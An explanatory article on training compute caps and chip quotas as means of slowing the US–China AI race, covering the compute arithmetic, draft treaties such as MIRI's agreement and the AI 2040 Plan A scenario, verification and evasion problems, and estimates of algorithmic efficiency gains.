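# Training compute caps and chip quotas as means of slowing AI races between states

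## What the two limits restrict, and what it means to slow a race

A training compute cap is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train any single AI model. A chip quota is a limit on the number of AI chips, processors specialised for training and running AI models, that a state may hold or import. People who propose these limits want to slow the competition between rival states, above all the United States and China, to build the most capable models, known as frontier models. No two rival states have yet agreed to either limit, though the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

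### How chips enter the making of a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical structure with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. To train one, a developer feeds it huge quantities of data, much of it text from the internet, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions. A language model learns chiefly by predicting the next word. The developer then improves the network with further practice and human feedback before running it for users, a stage called inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists the technical ingredients as data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", which skilled people combine. Chips do the computing at every stage, including the experiments researchers run to decide which methods to try at full scale.

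Their paper was the first full statement of the case that governments could steer AI through compute, an idea Tim Hwang had drawn attention to in 2018. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that anybody with a copy can duplicate, whereas chips are physical objects. A cluster of 20,000 H100s (the H100 was then the leading AI chip of the American designer Nvidia) draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, so it is hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can prevent others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. Chips also have published specifications, so an inspector can count them and add up their speed. They come from very few suppliers. In the 2020 to 2023 market figures that Sastry and colleagues cite, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of contract production of the most advanced chips, the Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the lithography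 machines this production needs, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip.

The same paper acknowledges that satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what runs inside it, that some sites could be underground, and that the compute behind a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Controlling compute is also much less effective once a model exists. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train and then run on a cluster of only a few. Anyone who wants to control dangerous models through chips therefore has a strong reason to act before the training run, when the developer still needs a very large and visible cluster.

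### The two limits and the formula that joins them

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Training compute is a total, in FLOP, while chip speed is a rate, in FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance that a car has travelled. Four quantities determine it:

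training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a training run achieves. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, units of about 10^15 FLOP per second.

A developer that runs 100,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 50% utilisation for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would use 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 8.64 million, or about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is close to the largest published estimates for a model released in 2025. The scale is realistic, since the research institute Epoch AI reports that xAI built a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s before it trained Grok 3.

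A cap limits the left side of the formula, the compute used in a training run, while a quota limits the number and speed of the chips but not how long they run. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between "FLOP caps" and "hardware caps", and notes that researchers short of hardware can run it for longer. So a state with a quota of 100,000 H100-equivalents could still carry out a 2025-scale run. It could do three in a year if it kept no chips for users or experiments, or it could continue one run for 200 days and reach twice the size. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would end a run on the same cluster after about 23 days, but the developer could then start training another model.

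A cap alone restricts only the size of a developer's largest training run, leaving its total use of compute unlimited. Under a quota alone, the developer decides how to divide a fixed stock of chips, so its largest run may keep growing for some time. Epoch AI made a similar point about commercial constraints, arguing that even if longer construction times slowed the growth of laboratories' chip stocks, training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because the laboratories could shift chips to training from other work.

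The formula is inexact because utilisation varies. Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation in one illustration, so that 100 H100s produce about 10^23 FLOP in two months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, equates 10^22 FLOP with about a week on 16 H100s, which at 10^15 FLOP per second per chip holds only if the chips run at nearly full speed. An inspector who knew the chips and the dates but not the workload could be wrong about the compute used by a factor of three.

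A cap forbids training runs above a set amount of compute, which also distinguishes it from the compute thresholds that have already appeared in law. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the European Union's AI Act contains a threshold that triggers extra duties. Pistillo and colleagues regard such thresholds as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the term "Compute Pause Button" for its version of a cap, a worldwide bar on training beyond a critical level.

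A chip quota can also limit production. Sastry and colleagues discuss a "compute quota" on the AI chips that manufacturers may produce each year, which limits the flow of new chips but not the existing stock. They list its drawbacks: higher prices, which hurt buyers who already struggle to afford chips, probable opposition from chipmakers, and less investment in factories that governments might later want. A production quota also gives a government no control over who gets the chips, whereas a quota on each state's holdings determines how they are divided between states, which makes it a matter of diplomacy rather than regulation.

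### Why each step costs a multiple of the last

How much a limit slows progress depends on what extra compute buys. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) restates the regularity behind most answers: during the main phase of training, a model's error falls as a power law in compute, with diminishing returns. Lower error is not the same as usable skill, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured skill separately. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale and fitted the relation

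C = k log F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute in FLOP, k is the gain from more compute, and b stands for the quality of the developer's methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, since within each family Meta had used one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168.

On their scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The formula implies that, with unchanged methods, a developer would need about 23 times more compute to cover half that distance and another 23 times more to cover the rest, or roughly 500 times in all. Each equal step in capability requires the same multiple of compute because the formula is logarithmic. The size of that multiple is uncertain, since the three Llama families gave values of k from 0.12 to 0.20. Over that range, the full step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take about 190 to 6,000 times the compute.

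OpenAI got from GPT-2 to GPT-4 through better methods as well as more training compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor A, the formula becomes C = k log(A × F) plus a constant, and the product A × F is called effective compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at about 10,000 times in training compute and about 80 times in efficiency, which together raised effective compute nearly a millionfold. Under a cap, effective compute still grows because A keeps rising while F is fixed.

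Two cautions apply to that last inference. According to the same work, scale and efficiency complement each other, so long-run projections of what one would achieve without the other are unreliable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which also treats the two as interchangeable, acknowledges that this holds only if better methods help equally at every scale, and cites research suggesting that they do not. If new methods help mainly in very large runs, a cap would limit capability more than the formula implies.

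### What "slowing" can mean

Governments might want a limit to slow the frontier's advance, keep the gap between rivals stable, or reduce the pressure to hurry. The formula shows why a limit that achieves one of these aims may not achieve the others.

Suppose a uniform cap binds two rivals, one of which used to train with ten times the compute of the other. The frontier slows because its largest source of growth has stopped. Both rivals now train at the same F, so the leader loses its compute advantage, which was worth about 0.39 points on the estimate of k above. Ho and colleagues found the frontier rising by 0.55 points a year, so the cap would shorten the leader's lead by about eight months, and only its better methods would keep it ahead. A quota that cut both states' chip stocks by the same proportion would leave the ratio between them, and so this part of the gap, unchanged.

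The logarithmic relationship also limits how much a leader loses by cutting its compute. A leader that halved the compute behind its best model would lose 0.12 points, or about two and a half months of frontier progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses this reasoning to argue that the United States would lose less ground by slowing than people usually think. However, the calculation covers only a single training run and leaves out the experiments that a developer with half the chips would no longer do.

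Washington would welcome a stable gap, but Beijing would see it as gradual defeat. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not sign an agreement that fixes it permanently in second place.

The pressure to hurry depends less on the size of the gap than on how long a state could safely wait if its rival cheated. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) separates three quantities that most discussion conflates. The capability gap is the distance between the two states' best models. The calendar lag, or lead, is the time since the leader stood where the follower stands now. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. In the paper's worked example, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to overtake a leader that halts, because about four fifths of its early progress comes from the leader's work and that help runs out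 as it closes in. These numbers come from a scenario, not measurements, so how they change matters more than their exact values. If the leader only slows down, catch-up time shrinks even when the follower never overtakes. If both sides stop, the capability gap stays constant, but catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and to 5.7 after two.

The time the leader has to respond to a cheat falls during the pause because both states keep installing chips, which would let a cheat make the same progress faster. A training compute cap without a chip quota would slow progress at the frontier but allow this buildup to continue. The gap between the two states would also narrow as the leader lost its advantage in compute, leaving it even less time to respond. The cap would also create an overhang, meaning capability that chips and methods already permit but the limit holds back, which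 could appear quickly once the limit ended. A quota that froze both states' chip stocks would prevent the buildup, but it would require a much more intrusive agreement.

None of this helps if leaders will not enter an agreement. When the AI industry proposed slowing frontier development in September 2026, President Trump rejected the idea within days, arguing that America must stay ahead of China (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*).

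### How a limit can fail to bite

A limit may be in force and still change little, most obviously because a state can use chips that the limit does not cover. Barnett describes smuggled chips that appear in no official record, chips in military data centres that a state will not open to inspectors, and distributed training, in which a developer spreads one large run over many clusters, each small enough to escape monitoring. A state can also rent computing power abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres where Chinese firms lease computing power, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times, 2026). A quota that counts only the chips on a state's own soil would miss all of these. Chips that a state holds outside the agreed count are undeclared chips. The less compute a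 dangerous model needs, the fewer undeclared chips a limit can tolerate.

The training compute needed to reach a given capability falls as efficiency improves, and Barnett cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold. A cap set at a fixed number of FLOP therefore loosens over time unless someone lowers it. A chip quota also loosens, because the same chips can train better models.

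Chips and models acquired before the agreement are the remaining weakness. A state that expects a limit has a strong incentive to buy chips early. Chips normally lose value as newer ones appear, but if a quota kept newer chips from everyone, older stockpiles would keep their value. Trained models are harder to deal with because they are files, and Barnett doubts that a state could ever prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

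Barnett argues that slowing AI development takes largely the same monitoring as halting it. If so, a mild limit may not be an easy first step.

### Where the evidence comes from

Since no rivals have agreed to either limit, all the evidence about them is indirect. Several groups have drafted agreements that show what a workable text would need to contain, but none has taken effect. Trends in efficiency suggest how long a fixed cap would remain effective, though researchers under a cap would have more reason to economise than those who produced the trend. Experiments with less compute give better evidence of cause and effect, but at scales far below the frontier. American controls on chip sales to China are the closest thing to a real quota, but the United States imposed them unilaterally while its own stock of chips kept growing. Models of a slowdown can include both rivals, but their results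 are only as good as their assumptions. Arms treaties and commodity quotas have decades of results, but for goods that do not improve every year through better software. Negotiations between Washington and Beijing show what each has been willing to discuss, which may differ from what either would sign.

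## Draft agreements that would cap training or chips

Anyone drafting an agreement has to decide what exactly to count, where to set the limit and who may inspect whom, while people who call for a slowdown can leave these questions open. Draft agreements are therefore useful evidence of what a working limit would need.

In 2023 the policy researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published a draft Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. It would ban any AI system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and require states to regulate systems above 10^21. OpenAI's GPT-4, released that March, was trained with more than ten times the cap. The ban covered possession and use as well as development, so states would have had to withdraw GPT-4.

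The draft treaty included few means of detecting violations. States would report their own large concentrations of hardware and promise to negotiate an inspection protocol and an international agency later. A conference in Geneva would review the threshold every year, and a state could leave with six months' notice. The draft set no limit on chips, so a government that distrusted its rival could have relied only on the rival's declarations and its own spies.

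### What MIRI's agreement would restrict

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group, published a much fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta. A conference version followed in July 2026. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they expect that building it with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The draft's fifteen articles would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

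Developers could use up to 10^22 FLOP on a training run without telling anybody. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would have to submit their code, training data and compute estimate in advance and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, with exemptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Unlike the 2023 treaty, it would let people keep using older models of any size, but it would cap further training of each one at 10^23 FLOP.

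The draft agreement would enforce its limit on operations by tracking chips. Each state would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared, monitored site. It would then update its register of clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of small clusters might have to move their hardware to a bigger facility and use it remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and members would by default refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement.

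Under these terms a state could hold any number of chips provided that inspectors could see them, so they do not set a chip quota. The provision closest to a quota is a power to limit the world's yearly production of AI chips, so that no state accumulates enough to race ahead soon after leaving the agreement. Scher and colleagues considered destroying chips and the factories that make them, which might force a state that cheated to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided against it to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and accept that a state could break out faster as a result.

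They also rejected the cheaper option of tracking only new chips. New production will soon exceed the existing stock, but they argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total.

Inspectors would also need to learn what the chips are computing. One simple method is to require slow network cables, because with 2025 techniques, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Reliable monitoring built into the chips would take an estimated two to five years to develop. Until then, the agreement would rely on people and cameras at the site, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

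The last main element restricts research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Without this restriction, improving methods would weaken the cap about threefold each year on the trend the drafters cite, and one invention as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, could weaken it suddenly. Enforcement depends on watching people. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, and propose interviews, resident auditors and asylum for whistleblowers. They admit that a handful of researchers pursuing a different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect than a large project.

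### Why the cap sits below models that already exist

The drafters estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train its R1 model and that OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 to train gpt-oss-120B, whose weights anyone can download. The cap would prohibit developers from training either model again, though the drafters think neither is dangerous in the way that concerns them.

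MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the draft limits training compute. The drafters would rather limit what models can do, but developers can measure that only after training, when a dangerous model would already exist, whereas they can estimate compute beforehand. Nobody knows how much compute would produce superintelligence, and the scaling laws described earlier can't be used to work it out because they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. The drafters compare this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake.

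They also expected that an agreement would take effect only one or two years after they wrote, and that by then 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model. They gave little weight to the fact that a higher cap would be easier to monitor, since 100,000 chips working on a 10^26 FLOP run are far more conspicuous than 1,000 chips working on a 10^24 one.

MIRI calls the training limits a gamble. The gamble is that 10^24 FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with the methods that exist when the agreement starts, and that 10^22 FLOP, the most anybody may use unsupervised, is too little even with methods that researchers discover illegally afterwards. Above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors could check that a run used only techniques on an approved list.

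The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the cap. Under the relation that Ho and colleagues fitted between compute and capability, a model trained at the cap with unchanged methods would score about 0.168 × ln 500, or 1.04 points, below a model from one of those runs. That is almost the whole distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and nearly two years of progress at the recent pace. The estimate is rough, because it applies a relation fitted to three model families across a very wide range of compute. If it is even approximately right, the best models in use would be ones that predate the agreement until better methods closed the gap.

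Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead as a drawback of their plan. But American companies could keep using the large models they had already trained, while Chinese developers could no longer legally train comparable ones. Unless the two sides shared or retired the older models, China would have reason to see the agreement as keeping it in second place, an outcome Salib expects it to refuse.

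### The arithmetic of sixteen chips

The drafters based the size of the largest unmonitored cluster on how long such a cluster would take to break the rules. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 8 × 10^15 operations per second. Dividing each threshold by that rate gives the first column of times below. The drafters' times are half as long because they assume developers train in a lower-precision number format, in which an H100 performs twice as many operations per second. Their definition of FLOP counts all of those operations.

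| Training compute | Place in MIRI's agreement | 16 H100s at 10^15 FLOP per second each | 16 H100s at 2 × 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring begins | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of older models | 5 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 4 years | 2 years |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Largest runs of 2025 | 2,000 years | 1,000 years |

One reader objected online that a limit of 16 H100s was too low. Models trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP had caused no catastrophe, the reader argued, and a cluster that would need 2,000 years to match them posed no threat within the life of any ban. The reader thought a 50-year margin was enough and allowed for a tenfold improvement in methods, which gives a limit of about 64 H100s.

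The drafters replied that most of the disagreement came from their starting point, a ban on training at 10^24 FLOP, which is far below the frontier. They also assume a faster number format, which halves every training time. Under these assumptions, a 64-chip cluster would reach the banned level in six months. Another reader pointed out that methods had improved more than tenfold over the previous 50 years. The 16-chip limit therefore makes sense only if one already accepts the 10^24 cap.

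The limit would still make an illegal new model slow to train, but an unmonitored cluster could reach the 10^23 FLOP cap on further training of an older model in ten weeks, and the weights of many such models are public. A cheat could also combine eight clusters of 16 chips, which would reach 10^24 FLOP in three months if they worked together with no loss of speed, for about $4 million at the drafters' 2025 price. The agreement would treat them as a single cluster as soon as they shared a job, so the arrangement would be illegal, but that would not make it easier to detect.

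Detecting violations is the harder problem. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100, and MIRI concedes that nobody could reliably monitor a limit of 16. A government that wanted to cheat would have no reason to stop at 16. With 5,000 hidden H100s, half the number that intelligence services could probably find, it would pass the 10^24 cap in less than three days and reach about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The agreement's protection against cheating by another state therefore depends mainly on finding mid-sized hidden sites, and the drafters propose doing this with sales records, power data, informants and short-notice inspections.

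### Who decides, and who can refuse

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would run the monitoring and propose new thresholds as the technology changed, and either government could veto its proposals. In an emergency, the body's director could immediately change a threshold for 30 days. A clear advantage of the consensus rule is that neither government could loosen the limits alone.

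The council's consensus rule also weakens enforcement. Short-notice inspections of suspected sites need consensus, so Washington or Beijing could block an inspection of its own territory, as well as a formal finding that it had broken the agreement. To compensate, the draft has each government run its own intelligence effort with full access to the technical body's data, and it authorises "protective actions". These begin with sanctions and visa bans and extend, as a last resort, to cyberattacks and air strikes on data centres, so enforcement between the United States and China ultimately rests on the threat of force. Other members promise not to treat such strikes as aggression, and the council reviews them afterwards.

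Withdrawal raises a similar difficulty. A state leaving the agreement must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its covered chips and chipmaking equipment. The drafters mention North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They suggest two stronger options but left them out of the text. Each side could install switches able to shut down the other's clusters, or both could move key data centres to third countries where others could seize or destroy them. A rival plan published eight months later made such vulnerability central.

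### Plan A and mutual compute destruction

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the earlier forecast *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It is a detailed fictional history that the group recommends rather than predicts, in which American and Chinese decisions delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Buteau, in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan Not a Forecast*, reads it as a test of the claim that governance has to take the form of a compute treaty if superintelligence is close.

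Plan A would let frontier AI keep advancing for a time, whereas MIRI's agreement would halt it. According to a summary of the scenario, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI grows quickly in the early 2030s, then governments pause it in the mid-2030s at about the level of a human genius so that researchers can work on making such systems safe. Millions of these systems then go into use. Joint tracking covers 98.5% of chips, at audited data centres called "whitesites", according to the summary. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop, and the plan assumes that untrackable computing power would take about ten years to become feasible.

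Plan A's tolerance of 1.5% is much looser than MIRI's threshold of 16 chips. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, 1.5% would be 300,000 of them, enough to pass 10^24 FLOP within an hour. The plans can differ this much because a secret project would face different competition under each. Under MIRI's freeze, nobody else would be advancing, so even a modest secret project could take the lead. Under Plan A, a secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips would compete with declared projects that have more than 60 times as many and are still improving. That safeguard lasts only until the declared projects stop advancing in the mid-2030s pause.

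Consumer hardware could raise the untracked share. Under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, consumer chip production heading for about twice current levels would be a warning sign. Governments might then need a cap-and-trade system for those chips, a redesign that makes them useless for AI training, or both.

Plan A is also meant to slow improvements in methods, but unlike MIRI's proposal, it would do so by making AI research public, so that outsiders could spot dangerous developments early. In the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that openness would spread a highly efficient algorithm to everyone, and proposed keeping research secret while placing American and Chinese staff in each other's laboratories. Another asked what would then stop the two governments from secretly running the algorithm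 they both had.

In a comment, a staff member of Lightcone, which worked on the scenario, favoured a third option. Governments would severely restrict the supply of chips instead of building many more data centres, and let methods advance at whatever pace that allowed. The commenter guessed that this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. This scheme relies more than the others on limiting the quantity of chips, but it is only a sketch.

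Plan A enforces its bargain through "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Each state could destroy the other's AI computing power if it accepted the loss of its own. To make the threat credible, the plan puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that vulnerability does not necessarily produce stability, because nuclear deterrence depends on weapons that survive a first strike. A data centre within the rival's reach is instead a valuable hostage, and its owner may feel pressure to act first in a crisis or a false alarm.

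The most developed criticism, made in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that the plan describes in detail how governments would see each other's use of compute, but hardly at all how they would decide which uses to forbid. The essay cites an episode that the scenario sets in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators think it is safe. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that binds both sides. Under the scenario's general rule, practices become forbidden once a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", regard them as unsafe.

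The critic argues that agreements between equals exist to narrow this kind of bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure does. The critic also argues that a government would hesitate to expose its economy to destruction without knowing what would happen first. The gap may also be hard to fill, because a tie-breaking rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing. One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but thought transparency plus mutual vulnerability would still improve on the present.

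The critic also argued that radar can show missiles in the air, whereas experts would disagree about whether an advance in AI was dangerous. A state might also destroy everyone's compute for unrelated reasons, such as its economy depending less on chips than its rival's. MIRI's draft does include a procedure for deciding when to act, but each of the two governments can veto action against itself, so a serious dispute would probably still leave each state to act on its own judgement.

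The monitoring would also reduce privacy, which negotiators for the two superpowers might not mind. The same essay reports that Plan A would cap the AI services that keep no record of a user's requests at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, with a further 100 million under a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. Up to 100 billion would carry no such guarantee. In an economy that ran on AI, governments could therefore read most of what people and firms did with it. The author who replied said that the plan would still work with a much larger private share.

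| | 2023 draft treaty | MIRI's agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object limited | Training compute of any one system | Training compute, unmonitored clusters and AI research | Uses of tracked chips that governments judge unsafe |
| Number | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, regulation above 10^21 | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, monitoring above 10^22, clusters above 16 H100-equivalents at declared sites | 98.5% of chips tracked |
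| Who decides | Member states, later an agency | The United States and China, by consensus | Governments, by bargaining |
| How the limit changes | Yearly review | Technical body proposes, either government can veto | Case by case |

### What the drafts leave untested

Drafting an agreement shows whether its parts fit together, but not whether inspectors would find the chips or whether the numbers are right. Scher and colleagues call many of their figures guesses. They cite treaty precedents for most articles, but only to show that states have accepted similar provisions, not that those provisions would work for AI.

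A draft agreement cannot show that any government would sign it. In 2025 the MIRI team judged that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to sign one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) therefore suggests a staged approach. The two governments would first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure and begin tracking their own chips. They would then open direct channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. Only after that would they negotiate verifiable limits on training and test inspection methods together. Plan A depends on China wanting a deal out of fear of falling behind. The reply to the critic accepts that this argument weakens considerably if China catches up, or fails to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal.

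In their conference version, Scher and colleagues also state that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make it less effective. According to the commentary, the drafters thought in August 2025 that existing models could not obviously do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training and largely ignore the running of finished models. If models can do that research, inspectors would have to monitor what every large cluster is running, which the drafters expect to be more expensive and more intrusive, and perhaps impossible.

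## Measured efficiency gains and how long a fixed cap lasts

How long a fixed cap remains useful depends on how fast efficiency improves. Barnett cites a range of threefold to sixtyfold a year for the fall in compute needed to reach a given capability. At the low end, a developer that obeyed a cap of 10^24 FLOP would need almost six years to match the largest models of 2025. At the high end, it would need about eighteen months.

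### How researchers measure efficiency

The simplest way to measure efficiency gains is to choose a test score and record how much compute successive models needed to reach it. If the first model to reach the score used 10^25 FLOP and another used 10^24 a year later, efficiency rose tenfold in that year. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that newer methods could match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, with 44 times less compute.

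The measured efficiency gain depends heavily on which score the researcher picks. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed to classify 60% of test images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every three weeks. Over a year, the first rate amounts to a threefold gain and the second to a gain of more than 100,000-fold, which is implausible as the real pace of invention.

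Fitting one statistical model to many systems avoids relying on a single score. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) covers about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, all scored on how well they predicted standard collections of text. It fits a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's score from its size and training data, and lets both count for more the later the model appeared. The rate at which they count for more is the efficiency trend. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which is the source of the familiar figure that efficiency triples each year. The estimate is best treated as historical, because the data stop in 2023 and leave out post-training, the practice and feedback that follow the main phase of training. Post-training produced "reasoning" models,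 which work through a problem at length before answering.

The 2025 capability scale described earlier gives a higher figure. Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 and attributed the rest of the frontier's rise, 0.297 points a year, to better methods. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The weak point is k, which they estimated from only twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold gain and the Llama 3.1 family a twentyfold one, because Llama 3.1 gives a smaller k, so more of the progress is attributed to methods. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 (no gain) to 50.

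In December 2025 Aaron Scher, a co-author of MIRI's draft agreement, published a much higher estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He returned to the simple method, using models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten common tests. For each level of the index, he tracked the smallest amount of training compute that had reached it so far and fitted a line to the decline. The median level gave a gain of 16× per year. An average weighted by his own judgement of each level gave 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

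The results for each level are very noisy, with yearly gains ranging from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The largest gain comes from a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, with an unusually large training run. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, and Scher agrees that nobody discovered a tenfold efficiency improvement in that week. A critic in the comments argued that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and one of Meta's Llama models, both widely thought inefficient. Scher removed them and still got a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests and partly because reasoning models use extra compute when they answer. But both agreed that a threefold gain was too low. For the year to September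 2026, Scher expected the compute needed for one high score to fall twentyfold, and the critic expected it to fall about thirteenfold.

Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 and 2025 papers, compared these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He thinks the evidence is poor, but doubts that such different methods would all find rapid progress by coincidence. His best guess, including post-training, is a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

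### The arithmetic of a cap's lifetime

Suppose that a model takes F operations to train with today's methods, and that better methods cut the requirement by a factor g each year. After t years a developer needs only F / g^t to match it. A cap of C operations stops holding developers below that model's level when F / g^t equals C, so

t = ln(F/C) / ln(g)

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about 500 times MIRI's cap.

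That value of F is probably too high. Evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* on the AI news site Transformer. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4, and Ho notes that GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. The table therefore also gives the times for a frontier that needed only 10^26 FLOP.

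| Yearly gain (g) | Estimate | Years until a 10^24 run matches the frontier, if F = 5 × 10^26 | Years if F = 10^26 | Cap needed after two years to keep the force of 10^24 today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, 2026 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.9 × 10^21 |
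| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 × 10^20 |

A fivefold error in F changes how long the cap lasts by at most a year and a half, whereas the choice of g changes it by about four years. If a developer has already trained a model with five times Grok 4's compute, the cap would last 1.5 years longer at a threefold annual efficiency gain and five months longer at a sixtyfold one.

The formula assumes that g is constant over time and equal at every scale, but nobody has confirmed either at the frontier. It also assumes that every developer knows the best methods, although some leading laboratories now withhold theirs. It counts only training compute, so a developer that gets better answers by letting a model work longer on each question would reach a given capability sooner than the formula predicts. If the cap is set at the current frontier, F/C is 1 and t is zero, so the cap would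 cause no pause. It would only remove the contribution of growth in training compute, which has risen about fivefold a year since 2020.

### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher separates two kinds of progress that usually share a name. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat what a model has already done. Frontier progress is the rise in what the best models can do with a given amount of compute. Catch-up progress is easier to measure because it requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates. Measuring frontier progress requires knowing how old methods would have performed at a scale nobody tried.

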